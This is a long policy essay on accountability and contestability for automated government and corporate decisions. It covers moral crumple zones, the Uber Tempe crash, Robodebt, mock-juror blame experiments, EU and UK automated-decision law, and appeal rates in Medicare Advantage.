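Some people believe that a person must make certain decisions however accurate machines become. Pope Leo XIV took a similar position on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Catholic World News reports that he also warned against giving AI systems legal personhood, because it could obscure human responsibility. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm commentary from In Principle, similarly argues that in the EU's AI Act, legislators put humans first as a matter of values, even though machines may exceed human abilities at some tasks.

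An error rate cannot refute this view, but the view affects what the person's role should be. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns for the claim that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq for doubts about a general right to a human decision. Both points seem right, since sentencing someone to prison takes far more judgment than adding up payslips. Someone who accepts the Pope's position therefore has good reason to want a judge who decides the sentence rather than one who approves a machine's recommendation.

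### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. News coverage and the design of the system can produce this misplaced blame without anyone planning it.

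One of her cases is the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they were relying on misleading instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the best-known recent case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the car's overseer. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator to intervene.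 Vasquez, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had made her job harder. Fortune (2019) reports that the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that its testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

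The consequences for the company and the driver were very different:

| | Uber | Rafaela Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| Civil claim | Settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms | Not part of the reported settlement |
| Criminal case | A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" in March 2019 | Charged with negligent homicide in September 2020 |
| Outcome | No criminal charge | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023; three years' supervised probation |

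*Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported the settlement, and the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) made the decision about Uber. The dates of the charge and the plea come from Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which also raises the question of whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

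The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said she was watching a television show, while her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was reading a work messaging program. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with a single employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

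Both could be right. Long spells of passive monitoring make distraction predictable, so Uber's managers could have foreseen it, but Vasquez could still have put the phone away. It was unfair that the company paid money while Vasquez, who had the least power over the design, got a criminal record.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit fits the idea less well. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched an old driving licence photo of Williams to a poor image from the shop's camera. The report of the match included a warning that it was not grounds for arrest. A detective then showed Williams's photo, among others, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

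Several people were in the loop, and none of them stopped the error. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, but also said the software on its own would misidentify people about 96% of the time. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that followed solely from one.

Unlike Vasquez, the detective had days to act and could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. It was fair to blame the detective for not doing so, and the department for letting officers use such unreliable matches without requiring independent evidence.

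### What a caseworker's signature proves

The two cases suggest that a signature puts accountability in the right place only if the signer could have caught the error with the time, information and authority they had. Suppose the agency has 50 caseworkers. At a detection rate of 30%, they approve 3,500 wrong decisions a year, or an average of 70 each. If one of those refusals leads to an eviction and a newspaper story, the agency can discipline the caseworker who signed it, but the other 49 have much the same record. That caseworker would be disciplined for being unlucky, and nobody would have asked why the agency kept using the tool after the test.

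Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, worries that officials will stay formally responsible while losing the practical ability to judge. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare loose talk of a human in the loop to greenwashing, because it reassures people without telling them what the human does. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish between people who can only stop a system, people who make the final choice, and people who work with the system throughout. They want the law to assign responsibility according to these roles and warn against "scapegoating", since many failures are outside the person's control.

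Defenders of signatures can rightly say that the threat of blame makes a caseworker who skips files out of laziness more careful, and the agency should be able to discipline such a person. But the threat can't give caseworkers skill or time they don't have, and it can make their choices worse. Htin writes that social workers who use predictive tools face blame either way. If they override the tool and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for the bias.

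### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments confirm part of this. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories about pedestrian deaths involving cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human, as Elish's theory predicts. An overseer who misses a machine's error is in the same position as the human in that second case.

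A robot's design also affects how much people blame it. Danaher describes research by Kim and Hinds in which people assigned more responsibility to a delivery robot when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Danaher worries that manufacturers could exploit such tendencies to draw blame away from themselves.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had used no AI, in others an AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

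| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist significantly more harshly when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, but not significantly less harshly when the AI had made the same mistake. Radiologists who know this have a reason to accept every flag, including false ones, and patients would then undergo more unnecessary tests. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened the effect, most clearly in the brain bleed case, so courts should probably let jurors hear such figures.

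A later experiment by the same group suggests that procedure matters too. About three quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, but just over half did when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, although the patient suffered the same harm. A second reading might do the same for a caseworker, even if it caught no more errors.

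The participants read short stories online and, unlike a jury, didn't hear witnesses or argue with each other. They were also judging a civil claim, and it takes much more to convict someone of a crime. Even so, the results suggest that a named overseer may get more blame than they deserve.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the hardest case for anyone who wants to abandon human checks. To find people it had overpaid in benefits, the government compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. Previously, when the figures did not match, a compliance officer would investigate and could ask employers for payslips. From 2016 the government largely removed that step and instead asked recipients to explain the difference themselves, sometimes years later. If they did not, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated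 a debt.

Averaging income over the year fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses their job and honestly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing.

It was also unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had claimed about A$1.76bn from some 433,000 people without a valid basis, and had collected A$751m of it. The government repaid the money and has since agreed to pay compensation of A$112m and A$475m in two settlements. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

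Holding people to account took longer. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. None of these findings was a criminal conviction. Some of those still employed were reprimanded, fined or demoted, but the code provided no penalty for those who had left. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

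Robodebt shows that removing human checks can be disastrous when the checks work. The compliance officers had been gathering evidence that the machine lacked, rather than approving its answers, so they could tell a real debt from a false one. An agency that stops requiring nominal approval should keep this kind of enquiry.

It is much less clear that signatures would have helped. An officer who signed each averaged debt would have been approving an unlawful method. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts, but they let it continue. There was also no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because the software learned nothing and did what officials had designed it to do, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation. The responsible people were identifiable from the start,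 but nobody with power over them held them accountable in time.

### Who could answer instead

The simplest substitute for an overseer's signature is a law that assigns the decision to an official. Australia's social security legislation treats a decision made by a computer program as the decision of the department's secretary. Without such a rule, a court may find that no decision exists. In 2018 the Federal Court of Australia held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Designating a decision-maker gives the claimant someone to bring a legal challenge or appeal against. But the social security rule was already in force during Robodebt, so designating an official does not ensure that the official knows what the computer is doing.

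Since 2016, British banks have had to assign each important area of the business to a named senior manager. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can punish the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a move to a new computer system that had locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018. They held him responsible for not making sure the supplier was ready, even though he had not written the faulty software.

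That model suits the benefits tool well. A senior manager can read the detection test results, pay for repairs, renegotiate the contract or switch the tool off, none of which a caseworker can do. The agency must choose someone who has these powers, because a junior "accountable official" with a title and no budget would be a new crumple zone, blamed for failures they had no power to fix.

Rules can also place duties on the agency and its head. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to stop using it if it does not meet minimum standards, although senior officials can grant waivers. For the benefits tool, legislators could require the head of the agency to certify every year how many decisions were wrong, how that compares with caseworkers working alone, and why the agency should keep using the tool.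 The head would then have made their own decision based on evidence, and could not claim to be unaware of the results. Robodebt suggests that penalties should also apply to people who have since left their posts.

A log can help explain a refused claim by recording which version of the tool handled it, what income figure the tool used and which rule led to the refusal. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep such logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for a claimant who discovers the error a year later. Published reasons for adopting the tool can help explain why the deployer accepted a certain number of errors.

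| Substitute | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Designated decision-maker | Someone who must defend the decision in law | Whether that person knew or controlled anything |
| Named senior manager | Personal penalties for failing to take reasonable steps | Errors that occur despite reasonable steps |
| Duty on the agency head | A documented choice to keep using the tool | Heads who leave, and ministers who pressed for the scheme |
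| Logs and published reasons | An explanation of the refusal and of the policy | Blame and punishment |

None of these approaches fully establishes criminal guilt. Danaher discusses a doctrine of command responsibility, under which company leaders would answer for their robots as officers answer for troops. Announcing the rule in advance would make it fairer and might encourage caution. But Danaher cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A strict version of the doctrine can punish people who do not deserve it, but relaxing it may leave nobody to punish.

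Legislators can still make some conduct a crime. British law already allows up to seven years in prison for a senior banker whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail. A similar offence could cover a manager who hides a failed detection test, or who knows that a tool is causing grave harm and recklessly keeps it running.

If the managers tested the tool honestly, acted on the results and still refused a valid claim, nobody has committed a crime. The claimant is owed money, an explanation and a correction, and may reasonably feel that this is not enough. A caseworker's signature would not make anyone guilty, because failing to catch an error that few caseworkers could have caught is not a crime either.

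## Can people still contest decisions that no human reviewed?

Contestability is the practical ability of a person affected by a decision, such as a claimant whom an agency has wrongly refused, to challenge it and have it changed. Defenders of human-in-the-loop requirements fear that removing the overseer will also remove contestability, because people cannot argue with a tool.

But an overseer and an appeal reviewer do different jobs. The benefits agency's 50 caseworkers check 100,000 claims a year, or about 2,000 each. The tool has decided most of these correctly, and the caseworker mainly sees the data the tool saw. An appeal reviewer sees only the cases in which someone has objected, and the claimant can explain what went wrong. Suppose the tool refuses a cleaner's claim because a payslip shows €2,400 for March. A caseworker with only the payslip would have no reason to doubt the refusal,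 but the cleaner knows that the employer paid two months' wages at once and can send a letter to prove it.

In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, likewise points out that the person affected matters as well as the system's operator. That person has to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge its role, and have somewhere to take the challenge.

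The agency could therefore stop checking every claim and still employ people to hear appeals, but in practice appeals might stop working too. A caseworker who decides a claim usually leaves notes and can give reasons. If nobody has opened the file, the claimant may receive a letter stating only that their income is too high. They then cannot tell whether the tool misread a payslip or applied the wrong rule, so they do not know what evidence to send. An agency that removed its caseworkers to save money may also have few people left who can hear appeals.

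Nominal human review hardly helps people contest a decision, since a caseworker who approved a refusal in a minute cannot explain it. Legislators who drop the requirement for human review should require the agency to keep the evidence in each case, state the decisive facts in its decision letter, and give claimants access to staff who can change the decision.

### Explanations and challenges under EU law

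Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a solely automated decision. These rights apply if the decision was necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consented to it. If national law authorises the decision, as it probably would for a benefits agency, that law must provide its own safeguards. Article 22(3) sets no deadline for the review, and the human who intervenes can work for the organisation that made the decision.

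A caseworker's approval may therefore cost the claimant the right to contest, unless a court applies the SCHUFA ruling to the agency.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what people must be able to find out before they contest an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

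For the cleaner, such an explanation could be that the tool would have approved the claim at an income of €1,200 a month. The cleaner would then know which fact to dispute, but not that the tool makes the same mistake about everyone whose employer pays late. An explanation that is good enough for one appeal may therefore fail to expose a fault that affects hundreds of people.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has significant effects. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so a claimant would have it even if a caseworker signed the refusal. But the claimant needs another law to get the decision changed.

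It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU has postponed the main duties in one chapter to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies benefits tools as high-risk is in the chapter with the postponed duties, so an agency could argue that Article 86 does not cover those tools until December 2027.

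### Britain's wider permission

Britain has made it easier to automate decisions and relies more on people challenging them afterwards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a disability benefit would be harder to automate than a payment based on income alone.

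The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's approach to AI had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reports.

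Removing the human reviewer may be a less drastic change for claimants whose caseworker only rubber-stamps refusals. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a rubber stamp should not deprive them of the safeguards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that under the law, human review now both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and serves as one of the safeguards if it is. If an agency openly let its tool decide alone, it would owe every refused claimant a way to contest the decision, which it would not owe under these provisions if it claimed meaningful human involvement.

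Many organisations may misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions without realising it. As a result, they did not know which safeguards they had to provide.

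*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, has a new section on the safeguards and will inform a statutory code. The consultation closed in May, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Enforcement is also a weakness. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the ICO was threatened with legal action over accusations that it ignored thousands of complaints.

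If a caseworker is meaningfully involved, the claimant needs another way to contest the decision. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq looks for one in the 1976 *Tameside* case, in which the House of Lords held that the education secretary had not found out enough before overruling a council's plans for its schools. Under *Tameside*, public authorities must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision requires. Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation should also have to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable.

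On this argument, the benefits agency would be vulnerable to legal challenge if it had never measured the tool's error rate, or if it had measured the caseworkers' detection rate and ignored the result. But the standard is hard for claimants to meet, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough.

### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights said

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded on 14 September 2026 that British law does not protect people adequately against AI. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* warns that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and that gaps between regulators will leave some victims without redress. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm.

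The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. It recommends stronger safeguards for automated decisions, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a single statutory body to which people could take concerns. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that organisations would have to disclose when they use AI with significant effects and provide a "full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose.

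A stricter test of meaningful human involvement would help the agency's claimants even if it didn't improve caseworkers' performance, because more decisions would count as solely automated and more people could contest them. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

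### A right to contest or a right to a good machine

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions. American proposals at the time focused on checking systems before use and managing their risks as a whole. The new right would be modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. Two traditional reasons for due process also apply to AI decisions. Hearing the affected person can correct mistakes, and it treats them as someone whose account matters.

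They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it regulates only the procedure or also what counts as a good reason to change the decision. The GDPR sets a broad procedural standard, so a claimant may contest a decision but cannot tell from the text how long the agency has to respond or what it must consider. American credit-card law is much more precise. A customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, and the bank must finish within two billing cycles. A benefits law could be equally specific, for example by requiring the agency to reverse a refusal within 30 days if a payslip disproves the income figure it used.

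Aziz Huq (not Samiul Huq) opposes a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that none of the usual justifications, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, supports one. He proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

The benefits example supports part of his argument. If caseworkers alone err more often than the tool, a right to have a caseworker decide from the start would harm many of the people it was meant to protect.

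People still need a way to appeal, even when the tool is good. A score is calibrated if events that it rates 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. If a calibrated tool refuses everyone it rates 90% likely to be ineligible, about one in ten of those people is entitled to the money. The cleaner may be among them, and the agency could prove that its tool was well calibrated without discovering that the tool had misread the payslip.

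Claimants would also find Huq's right difficult to use alone, since measuring a tool's error rate would take thousands of decisions and the correct answer to each. A regulator or a group of claimants could better enforce it. Kaminski and Urban's right suits a person who knows a fact that the tool has missed.

Huq's argument suggests that a human need not handle every stage of an appeal. When the cleaner sends the employer's letter, the agency could correct the income figure and run the tool again, which might settle the case in minutes. A person would need to hear the appeal only if the new result was still a refusal, or if the dispute concerned something the tool could not assess.

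### Most wrong refusals are never appealed

The right to contest corrects an error only if the person affected uses it. Suppose all 5,000 of the tool's errors are wrong refusals. If 12% of those claimants appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, then

5,000 × 0.12 × 0.80 = 480

The agency corrects 480 errors, or 9.6%, and the other 4,520 stand. Even a tribunal that never made a mistake would correct only 600. If appeals succeeded at the same rate, 62.5% of the wrongly refused claimants would have to appeal to correct half the errors.

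These rates are close to those of Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. For some treatments, the insurer must give permission beforehand, which is called prior authorization. The American figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF.

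| | Benefits example | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted | 5,000, all wrong | 4.1 million, right and wrong |
| Share appealed | 12% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80.7%, wholly or partly |
| Refusals changed | 480 | About 380,000 |
| Share of all refusals changed | 9.6% | About 9.3% |

The Medicare figures include decisions made with and without AI, so they are evidence about appeals rather than automation. They also do not show that four in five denials were wrong, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and KFF notes that some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor later supplied. Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

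KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The rules did not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate from these data what share of all denials were reversed on appeal.

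The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to a tool's accuracy. Suppose an agency's tool wrongly refuses 5,000 claims, 600 of those claimants appeal, and 480 of them win, a success rate of 80%. If the agency also refuses 30,000 claims correctly, and 2% of those claimants appeal and lose, that adds 600 failed appeals. The success rate falls to 40%, although the tool has made the same 5,000 errors.

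### Appeals that help more than one person

One successful challenge can reveal an error that affects many other people, according to *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article on government AI. Whether those people benefit depends on what the agency does next. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) reports that the chair of an American nursing home association told a trade newspaper he had helped residents of his homes appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". The insurers evidently kept refusing after they lost.

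Several designs could make up for the small number of appeals:

| Design | Does it help people who do not appeal? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reopening of similar cases | Yes, once somebody with the same problem wins | The agency has to find the cause of the error |
| Payment during the appeal | No | Some money goes to people who are not entitled to it |
| Independent tribunal | Only if its rulings change other cases | Slower and more expensive than internal review |
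| Random audits | Yes | Most of the refusals checked are correct |
| Group complaints | Yes, for members of the group | Somebody has to organise and pay for them |

Automatic reopening suits software particularly well, because a program tends to repeat its mistakes. A tired caseworker's slip reveals little about other files, but a tool that misreads one late payslip will probably misread them all. If a fault affects *n* people and each has a 9.6% chance of appealing and winning, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

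1 − (1 − 0.096)ⁿ

The chance that at least one person appeals successfully is 64% for a fault that affects ten people and more than 99% for one that affects 50. Suppose 60 faults, each affecting 50 people, cause 3,000 of the tool's errors, and the other 2,000 are isolated mistakes. Reopening every similar case after a successful appeal would correct about 3,170 errors, instead of the 480 that individual appeals alone would correct.

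The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agency traces every fault to its cause and that people decide independently whether to appeal. If the tool mishandles claims from people who cannot read the refusal letter, the agency might never discover the fault.

Random audits reach those people. If experts recheck one in ten of the agency's 35,000 refusals, they will find about 500 wrong ones among the 3,500 files, provided they recognise every error. The appeals correct roughly as many with less work, but audits also give the experts an unbiased estimate of the error rate and let them report recurring faults to the team that reopens similar cases.

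The agency could staff both the appeals and the audit without keeping a caseworker on every claim. If an appeal takes a full day, 1,200 appeals would occupy about six people for a year. At half a day per file, the audit would occupy another eight. That is 14 of the 50 caseworkers, and the reopened cases would need some of the others.

Continuing payment during an appeal shifts the cost of delay from the recipient to the agency. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. If an appeal takes four months and the benefit is €500 a month, an unsuccessful appeal could cost the agency €2,000 that it may never recover, so it has a reason to decide quickly. The rule is less suitable for new claims because there is no payment to continue, though an agency could make emergency loans.

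Outside review may also improve the insurer's own review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Other American plans in KFF's data have no automatic referral, and their insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed denials: 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare insurers check more carefully. This is weak evidence because the plans differ in other ways. Automatic referral also means that a tired or ill claimant does not have to appeal twice.

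A bad system can stay in place even when people can appeal its decisions to an independent tribunal. From 2017, members of Australia's appeals tribunal rejected Robodebt's income averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it. When a tribunal finds a method unlawful, the agency should therefore have to stop using it or promptly challenge the ruling in a higher court.

Group complaints make it possible to examine the tool itself. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho sued together over a formula that set their care budgets. In 2016 a federal judge found the formula so unreliable that it violated due process. Someone appealing a single budget would have struggled to gather the evidence for that finding. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. At the benefits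 agency, a claimants' organisation would need the tool's error rates and a right to demand an investigation before any individual had won a challenge.

### Do appeal reviewers defer to the machine?

Appeal reviewers can suffer from automation bias too, because they know what the tool decided and may start by looking for reasons to uphold it. A reviewer who works for the agency may also hesitate to contradict a system that the agency has defended in public. Human review missed many errors in Michigan, where 44% of the fraud findings that a person had reviewed were still wrong.

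Appeals have two advantages over routine checking. First, the claimant supplies evidence that the tool lacked and tells the reviewer where to look. Having information the tool lacked seems to have helped Allegheny County's screeners too. Second, errors are far more common among appealed decisions. In the benefits example, half of the 1,200 appealed refusals are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions.

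That higher error rate makes even weak reviewers useful. Suppose the agency's caseworkers hear the appeals and do no better than before, correcting 30% of errors and wrongly overriding 2% of correct decisions. They add more errors than they remove when reviewing ordinary claims, but on appeals they would correct 180 wrong refusals and wrongly grant only 12 claims.

That is still a poor result for claimants, because the agency would correct 3.6% of its wrong refusals instead of 9.6%. Only 192 of the 1,200 appeals (16%) would succeed, and managers could cite that low rate as evidence that the tool was accurate.

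The agency therefore has to test its appeal reviewers as it tested its overseers, by adding invented appeals with known answers to their queue. Some should contain strong new evidence, and others should contain only the claimant's insistence that the tool is wrong, because reviewers who catch only the errors that claimants can document will fail people who do not understand why they were refused. Colorado's rule that AI may not assist in the human review removes one reason to defer to the tool, but the reviewer will usually still know what the tool decided. Where the file allows it, a second reviewer could decide a sample of the same appeals without knowing the tool's decision, and the agency could measure how often the two reviewers disagree.
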